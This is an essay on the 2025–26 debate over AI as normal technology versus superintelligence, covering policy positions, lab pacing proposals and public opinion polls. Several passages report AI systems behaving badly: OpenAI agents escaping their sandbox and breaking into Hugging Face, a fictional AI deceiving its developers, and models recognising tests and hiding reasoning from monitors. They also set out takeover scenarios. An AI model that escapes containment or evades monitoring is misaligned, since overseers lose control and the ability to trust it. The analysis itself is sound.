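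"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true size might be zero and that research could find out. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was either 0 or 100 per cent, and further measurement resolved the doubt. This uncertainty is a good reason to do the research soon, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

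### Resilience or nonproliferation

If harm happens where people use AI, that is usually the best place to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into giving away a password. A language model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a human or an AI wrote the email.

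They extend this into a choice between two policies. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They reject nonproliferation, with few exceptions, for several reasons. The knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread, and costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. If many services relied on a few permitted models, one flaw would expose all of them. Only a few companies' researchers would have the access that safety research requires. A leak of one model could also undo the whole policy.

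Their suggestions for resilience include early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, incident-reporting requirements and more technical experts in government, all of which would help under any forecast. They treat open models, more competition and a variety of regulators separately, because these would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue this second group cautiously and be ready to change course.

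This is also why they think a compromise between the two camps would fail. Containing a superintelligence requires central control, while protecting people from powerful companies and governments requires spreading AI widely, so each side's remedy worsens the other's problem. They argue that weighing the dangers by probability doesn't help either, because there is no record of similar past events from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They think governments should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But reasonable people can reject their beliefs too, and leaving companies free to build what they like is also a decision that affects everyone else.

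### The clarifications of September 2025

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain separates better AI from its effects on society. They argue that this chain gives people many chances to intervene, since AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it. They think many readers already share this understanding and find it almost tautological, and say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to contradict the belief that AI is exceptional.

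They also explained why AI seems to spread faster than they claim. Companies now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas families in the 1990s waited years for computers and internet access to become affordable and learned to use them gradually. People now have to keep deciding whether to use AI, which is exhausting, and they mostly decide against it. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day.

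Narayanan and Kapoor see little middle ground with the superintelligence view, and their guide gives examples of failed conversations between the two sides. When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2035, they decline to answer because they think people's choices will settle it. The team sees this as a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. Scott Alexander, who works with that team, replied to them in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's blog. He argued that evolution on the savannah never selected people for accurate forecasting, so a machine could do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the evolutionary argument is irrelevant because forecasting skill comes from data, training and tools, all of which AI can improve.

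Alexander also thought they had said remarkably little about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. They replied that most obstacles to powerful AI lie outside its design, so improving the design won't remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

### What 2026 did to the argument

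AI capabilities in 2026 went well beyond what many sceptics expected. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still placed AI far below experienced academic mathematicians, even though an OpenAI model had disproved the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in May. The essay also mentioned that Claude, Anthropic's AI, had attempted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification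 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Even a famous proof is an invention, so it has almost no bearing on the argument about diffusion. Mathematics also resembles chess in that a computer can easily check the result and failed attempts hurt nobody, so rapid progress there fits the contrast between AlphaZero and self-driving cars. It fits less well with the claim that AI will overtake people at very few real tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One can still call that a person acting with the help of AI, but the description becomes less meaningful the more often the person can only defer to the AI.

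AI's progress in software challenges their view more directly. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI excelled at self-contained coding exercises but seemed to have only a modest effect on real software engineering. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this assessment is out of date. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticized Google for publishing neither the code nor the thousands of lines of instructions, and pointed out that students write simple operating systems all the time. But they accepted the growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

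According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That is a fair test, and the agents of 2026 come much closer to passing it than 2024 gadgets such as the Rabbit R1, which Kapoor and Narayanan found too slow and unreliable to be useful. Self-improvement is another weak point in their argument. The guide described researchers as nowhere close to it, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gradual increase in this kind of automation but did not expect it to matter much.

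The economy has changed far less. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that the evidence so far fit a normal general-purpose technology, citing average growth, American unemployment under 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. However, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and Head Topics (November 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

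AI has also been slow to change schools. In *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, Audrey Watters cites an interview in which Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy and a prominent promoter of AI tutoring, admitted that the revolution in teaching he had predicted had not happened yet.

The employment figures of 2026 favour the normal-technology view less than they seem to, because someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would also expect modest economic effects shortly beforehand. Fast adoption in high-stakes work such as medicine, or AI that clearly beat trained teams at forecasting elections, would better distinguish the two forecasts.

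Thompson's other objection is about danger rather than jobs. He argues that AI acquires abilities its developers did not foresee, including some that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so governments may need extraordinary rules that keep certain products off the market. The argument that AI will diffuse slowly doesn't answer this objection because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their reply that month, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a slow organisation to reorganise.

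Their reply therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders, who know their own systems best, now use them routinely. Teenagers took down major websites during the rough transition. Proponents of this view also argue that open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, so a ban would gain little time. They don't object to modest measures such as voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders a head start.

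They also explain why governments neglect resilience. Lawmakers have to fund it, and many agencies have to cooperate to protect schools, hospitals and power grids. They do not think the American government is good at this, and restricting a few companies is much easier. But this explanation weakens their advice. If the government can't organise the defences, the alternative to a flawed restriction may be no defence at all, which makes the months of delay from a restriction more valuable.

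### The present-harms case, and the objection to "normal"

People with the Present-harms view have a different objection, which starts from the decisions that organisations already make with AI about defendants, patients, tenants and pupils. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, DAIR holds that technology is never politically neutral. A system's design reflects the interests of those who paid for it, so making it more accurate may only help them pursue the same interests more efficiently. On this view, the solution is to change who makes the decisions, including the decision whether to build the system at all.

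On this view, the word "adoption" is misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor define it as a decision to use a technology, but a teacher whose school installs AI in its course software has not decided to use it. Watters objected to such a plan by OpenAI and the course software company Instructure in a column republished by the National Education Policy Center. She cited the technology writer Brian Merchant, who argues that AI use is growing because companies are forcing it on people, few of whom asked for it. Both sides of the debate over how fast AI is spreading may therefore be counting forced use as demand. However, many people do choose to use chatbots, so this can explain only part of the growth.

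In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given on 23 November 2026, Watters (2026) questioned the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was *AI Snake Oil* (2024). Watters asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and suggested that the public had simply got used to the deception. After weeks of computer outages and corporate scandals, it seemed strange to her to call anything about AI normal. She also argued that the word places AI in a familiar story in which technology always moves forward and moving forward is always progress.

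For this she drew on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* describes how scientific, corporate and military interests shaped the automation of American industry after the war. Noble argues that engineers depend on others for money and permission to do their work, so they learn to anticipate what those in power want. Automation then looks inevitable, although people with other interests might have designed it differently or chosen not to automate.

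Some of Watters's criticism doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She takes "normal" to mean mainstream and mundane, which they expressly deny, and they reject the idea that technology determines its own future as firmly as she does. She allows that her reading may be ungenerous. Her insistence that AI still doesn't work as advertised is also hard to defend for mathematics or software in late 2026. But the point about progress has some merit. Near the end of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the obstacles to diffusion as "roadblocks" and want policy to help remove them. That word fits only if one already wants AI to spread. For a tenant whose application an AI agent would judge, the same obstacles might be the only protection available.

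### Where their policies part

The two positions have much in common. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of systemic risks, which includes entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions, mass surveillance and concentrated power, closely resembles DAIR's concerns. They say these risks matter far more than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology, and they blame people and organisations pursuing their own interests, including under what they call "the current path of capitalism". Both groups want regulators to look at how organisations use AI, and both distrust proposals that would leave a few companies in control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to extraordinary restrictions partly because these respond to anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. That objection hardly applies to laws on harms AI already causes, so someone who accepts the normal-technology thesis need not oppose such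 laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise rules that label whole fields, such as hiring, insurance or benefits, as high-risk, because some tasks within each field are nearly harmless. They would probably let a welfare office use AI with few restrictions to read scanned forms, but regulate its use in deciding claims much more strictly. They worry that heavier rules would stop organisations from experimenting with AI the way factory owners once had to experiment with electricity.

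DAIR's researchers would ask the applicants first and accept a refusal. This protects people in a way that audits and circuit breakers can't, since a well-audited system can still serve a purpose its subjects reject. But Andreessen would point out that if the applicants refused, some of the people who then waited longer for their money would have had no vote either.

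## Why do people who expect superintelligence want opposite policies?

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that AI able to improve itself would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Many people at both extremes of the policy debate expect such AI to arrive soon and surpass humans. Yet MIRI's researchers want governments to halt its development, while Andreessen wants governments not to interfere.

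### How AI could speed up its own development

The mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

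Current versions of the argument require only that AI be good at AI research, most of which people do at a computer by writing code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Once AI can do these jobs, a company can run thousands of copies day and night. The copies find more efficient training methods, the company uses them to train a stronger AI on the same chips, and the stronger AI repeats the process. This loop is the recursive self-improvement that Alexander thought Narayanan and Kapoor had neglected.

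Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done doubles. If *r* is 1, every doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If *r* is 2, each takes about 0.7 times as long, so a first doubling of six months is followed by doublings of roughly four, three and two months. If *r* is one half, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the work. Nobody knows the value of *r* for research done mainly by machines. Whatever *r* is, the loop could also be slowed by a shortage of computing power for experiments, which extra researchers don't supply.

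Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the change could come suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when one model, only somewhat better than its predecessors at predicting text, began producing groundbreaking results one after another. Machine learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, so Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a similar run of results in their field as soon as 2027, though he admits that machine learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

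### AI 2027 and the forecasts of November 2026

The best-known account of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues at the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and the company's researchers find signs that their newest system is deceiving them. The scenario has two endings. In one, the people in charge continue because they fear losing their lead to China, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down, build a system they can understand better, and keep control.

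AI progress was at first slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. At the lower rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before accounting for any help from AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were only slightly earlier. They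 were based partly on how much AI was speeding up engineers.

In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated from inside access to Anthropic that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, a level that their 2025 scenario had placed five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

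All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a good deal. They define its arrival as the point when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their separate methods for forecasting when the superhuman researcher will arrive gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028.

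Much of this rests on one study of one company. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, largely accepts METR's result but points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether the acceleration can continue. OpenAI's progress in predicting text also sped up sharply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Both METR and Naam could be right, because METR's figure is about how fast models improve, while Naam's is about how long a job they can finish unaided. But it is hard to see how a company could dismiss its human researchers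 while its AI still failed at long, messy projects.

Mowshowitz, who fears catastrophe himself, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half in *Quickly, There's No Time*. That estimate seems reasonable, and it is high enough that what governments should do about it is a practical question for next year.

### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI's *The Problem* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both start from the claim that AI's abilities need not stop at the human level. Computers work faster than brains, and a company can run as many copies of a trained AI as its chips allow.

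A system that can carry out long and difficult projects has to keep steering towards a result when something gets in its way. This is all MIRI means when it says an AI has goals, and it doesn't require consciousness or feelings. Companies train their systems to persist in this way because customers want work finished.

Developers cannot write goals into an AI by hand, and many different goals could produce the same good scores in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans came to like sweet food and sex, and later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

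Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to take what people need to live, even if it didn't hate them, and it would be able to defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

The final step is about learning from mistakes. Companies can practise their methods on weaker systems, but those could not take over even if they tried. If the methods fail on the first system that could take over, nobody can try again. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary engineering depends on society surviving early failures, as it did with cars and aircraft, and MIRI denies that society would survive this failure.

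Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban in a single country wouldn't solve the problem, because one careless builder anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They want a treaty under which governments gather the most advanced chips where international inspectors can monitor them, ban both the training of stronger models and research into more efficient training, and stand ready to destroy any data centre used to break the rules. Someone could support such a halt without fearing AI itself, for example to stop one government from using superintelligence to dominate the others.

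Others in this camp would accept less. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align even a superhuman researcher. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. This assumes that people can do the work given time, while MIRI is much less hopeful about present methods.

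### Why Andreessen wants speed

In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen argues that economies grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep improving forever. He believes better intelligence improves every other technology, so he wants cheap intelligence and cheap energy to reinforce each other without limit. This resembles Good's loop, except that Andreessen expects people to remain part of it, with machines making them more capable. He also expects the gains to reach everyone, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create.

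This is why he blames delay for preventable deaths. He answers MIRI in a separate 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He thinks it is a category error to fear that AI will decide to kill people, because AI is math and code that people own and control, with no evolved drive to survive. He divides those who warn of disaster into sincere believers and people who would profit from rules that keep out competitors.

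Andreessen therefore wants companies and open-source developers to build AI as fast as they can, governments to use AI to defend against criminals who misuse it, and the United States to make sure that it and its allies get ahead of China. He thinks the greatest danger is that China wins.

Supporters of similar policies now have an organised lobby in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. OpenAI executives back it, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor (Fortune, 2026). In November Brockman also signed a proposal to limit how capable AI may become.

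### The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed

Pressure for limits had been growing inside the companies. In July, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that staff were asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing down. In August, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI paused parts of its development (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026), and Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

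On 30 November Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits, which could rise over time, on how much smarter than people a superintelligence becomes. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might slip beyond human control. The second is that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added: "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

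They favour perplexity, though they also use other tests. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. Pretraining loss is the average, over text the model has not seen, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

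Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures eight days earlier. On the company's own code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the models went from choosing among the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 and says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit for loss and on what they must achieve before going below it, such as a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before answering. He did not say what the first limit should be.

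Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but doubted that loss could serve as the limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, and that stage now adds much of a model's ability.

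Kaplan's comparisons, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, support this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. Kaplan also expects companies to game any single number, and warns that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a system to chase its score.

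He would combine several checks: tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the company. He would also make companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. Pachocki had already pointed out the problem with reasoning models and proposed using other measurements besides perplexity, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss. Limits on computing power, the obvious alternative, also have a gap, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Kaplan.

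Anthropic had also acted alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen safeguards and alignment. He asked for a federal law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and resident assessors, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Critics attacked Anthropic's approach from opposite directions. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a developer who works with AI agents objects that outsiders cannot confirm the delay because they never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's safety standards fall far short of what superintelligence needs, and that by racing to set an example it encourages everyone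 else to race.

### How hard alignment is

Amodei believes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI, and that good choices can make it very small. If he is right, occasional delays of a few weeks and some compulsory audits are sensible measures. They are a waste of time if alignment takes almost no extra effort, as Andreessen's argument implies, and far too weak if MIRI is right.

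Some of the evidence is encouraging. Anthropic's larger recent models scored better than its smaller ones in its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with averages falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But Kaplan himself cautions that more capable models are also better at recognising a test and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. He hopes that companies can keep up by making the monitors stronger too.

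Andreessen has asked what testable hypothesis lies behind the fear of extinction, which is probably the best objection to MIRI. MIRI expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, so it counts bad behaviour as evidence for its theory but doesn't count good behaviour today as evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people can test the earlier steps of their argument before it is too late. If those steps are right, systems should work around obstacles, pursue things their makers didn't intend, and behave differently when they notice a test. All of these have now happened, and the break-in at Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with the claim that code without a survival instinct does only what its owners want. These events support the claim that developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goals. They are much weaker evidence that the first serious failure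 would kill everyone, which is the claim that justifies a halt instead of stricter engineering.

Andreessen calls delaying AI a form of murder because of the lives AI could save, but a delay could save more. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1 per cent of everyone alive. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save more people now living, in expectation, than would die because of it. An accelerationist can reply that nobody knows whether a year's delay would lower the chance at all, and that time helps only if people use it well. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants delay for its own sake, but it doesn't support the murder charge, which also assumes that we know what would happen during that year.

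### Whether AIs would keep one another in check

Many people on the acceleration side worry less about a badly behaved AI because they expect many other AIs to counter it. If one company's agent attacks a bank, the bank's own agents defend it. Altman and Brockman make a milder version of this argument. They write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and that they want a competitive industry and not a single winner. OpenAI has also described a limited "defenders window" in which the strongest models can help people fix weaknesses before attackers have models as good.

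People who fear catastrophe give two reasons to doubt that a balance of power between AIs would protect humans. First, rival empires have often checked each other's power while both took land from people too weak to resist, and superintelligent systems might find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. Second, an intelligence explosion could end the balance. If each round of improvement is quicker than the last, a company a few months ahead at the start could end up so far ahead that its rivals' systems couldn't check its own. Accelerationists therefore can't easily rely on both a rapid explosion and a lasting balance of power. Those who expect AI to improve steadily, with several companies close together, have a much better case for expecting the balance to last.

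AIs already check each other on a small scale, and Kaplan's stronger monitors would also be AIs watching other AIs. Such checks work only if the monitor is not misaligned in the same way as the AI it watches. Two models trained by similar methods on similar data may well share the same faults.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

If the US is in a race with China, as Andreessen argues, even Americans who worry about superintelligence have a reason to keep building it, since stopping might just let someone else get it instead. Companies make the same argument about each other. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training of its most capable models in September, without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the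 same.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers reasons to doubt that China would overtake the United States. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The largest American labs have roughly sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about thirteen months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have older models to copy, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on American computing power would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk thinks it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

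This strengthens the case for a short pause or a steady slowdown, but does much less for an indefinite halt. A country that stops altogether will eventually lose any lead, and by these estimates China would be only a little over a year behind even if it had nothing to copy. The estimates also come from a period of fairly even progress. If a rival began recursive self-improvement after American companies had stopped, a lead of a few months could disappear.

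MIRI wants a treaty rather than an American ban. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that believed them would not want to win the race, since an uncontrolled superintelligence built in Beijing would kill people there as surely as one built in California would. Whether rivals would stop therefore depends partly on whether they too come to think alignment is hard. An accelerationist who doubts that Chinese leaders will ever think so can accept MIRI's argument about treaties and still refuse to stop first. Lifland and colleagues answer that an American company that built a superhuman AI researcher first, in 2027, might not stay ahead for long, because they expect China to be able to steal the training method and possibly the model itself.

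## How does the public see AI?

Most people, unlike Yudkowsky, Andreessen and Narayanan, have not had years to work out how their beliefs about AI fit together. Pollsters usually learn what the public thinks by asking people to pick an answer from a short list.

In *AI*, the American polling firm Gallup described a survey of 2–15 June 2025 in which adults had to choose between two statements. Forty-nine per cent chose the statement that AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which humans will learn to use "to improve their lives and society". Another 49 per cent chose the statement that it is "very different from the technological advancements that came before" and "threatens to harm ...".

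This even split is hard to interpret because both statements combine an opinion about how new AI is with one about whether it will do good. Accelerationists who think AI is both unprecedented and wonderful have to pick a statement they half disagree with, and so do critics who see it as an old kind of exploitation with newer software. In the same survey, 56 per cent expected AI to have more impact on society than the internet, so some who chose "latest in a long line" must have expected a very large change.

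Gallup found little difference between men and women or between age groups, but a wide gap by how often people used generative AI. Among those who used it every day, 71 per cent thought it was just another advance, compared with 35 per cent of those who never used it.

### Bad for society, good for me

Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026 for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. But 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, and 49 per cent said it was bad.

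These figures imply that between 7 and 50 per cent of people hold both opinions. The 57 per cent who called AI bad for society and the 50 per cent who called it good for themselves add up to 107 per cent, so at least 7 per cent must be in both groups. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller group, which is 50 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of 2 points, so the true minimum could be as low as 3 per cent. The real overlap is probably well above the minimum, which would require everyone who did not call AI bad for society to call it good for themselves.

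A retired teacher might, without contradiction, enjoy using a chatbot to write letters and still expect her grandchildren to have trouble finding work. Two surveys found more concern about AI's effects on society than on individuals. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, in which 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31 per cent expected one on themselves. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.6 per cent thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 per cent thought so for the average American. A majority worried about AI may therefore include many people who expect the harm to fall on others.

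Ipsos also found that most people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminate many jobs (65 per cent), leave people unable to make their own decisions (62 per cent) and increase economic inequality (54 per cent). One third saw a high risk of human extinction. Only 34 per cent saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, and 13 per cent that it would create many new jobs.

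### What the wording does

In 2026, several other pollsters asked Americans about AI disaster, in different words. Fox News asked voters about AI taking control. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for The Argument, an online magazine. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers Politico's poll, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey that followed warnings about rogue AI agents.

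| Poll | When and whom | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March, 1,004 registered voters | Extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% |
| The Argument, described by Jain | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, reported by The Express Tribune | September, Americans | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
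| Quinnipiac University | September, 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Polls on whether AI threatens human survival have produced figures as far apart as 27 and 73 per cent, mostly because they differ in how much a respondent has to believe to be counted. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can truthfully be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but would not call extinction likely. The lowest figures, 27 and 33 per cent, came from the two polls that asked about a likely extinction or a high risk of one. Those polls were four months apart and one covered only registered voters, so they are poor evidence of a rise. Together, the polls suggest that about three Americans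 in ten think extinction from AI is a serious prospect, and that perhaps twice as many worry about it to some degree.

Fox News asked voters how concerned they were about people losing control of AI, which could happen without human extinction. The reported answers were "extremely," "very," "not very" and "not at all" concerned, so a mildly worried voter had to choose between "very" and "not very."

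Concern about survival can also be concern about people misusing AI, rather than about machines acting on their own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar result from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adates conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use them to harm others.

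Fewer people mention catastrophe when nobody suggests it to them. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. According to a summary by New Space Economy (2025), 17 per cent mentioned losing control of the technology, 11 per cent malicious uses such as scams and hacking, and 9 per cent job losses. Job loss comes near the bottom of that list, although about two-thirds of Americans call it a high risk when a pollster names it. Naming any risk, not just extinction, therefore seems to make more people report it as a concern.

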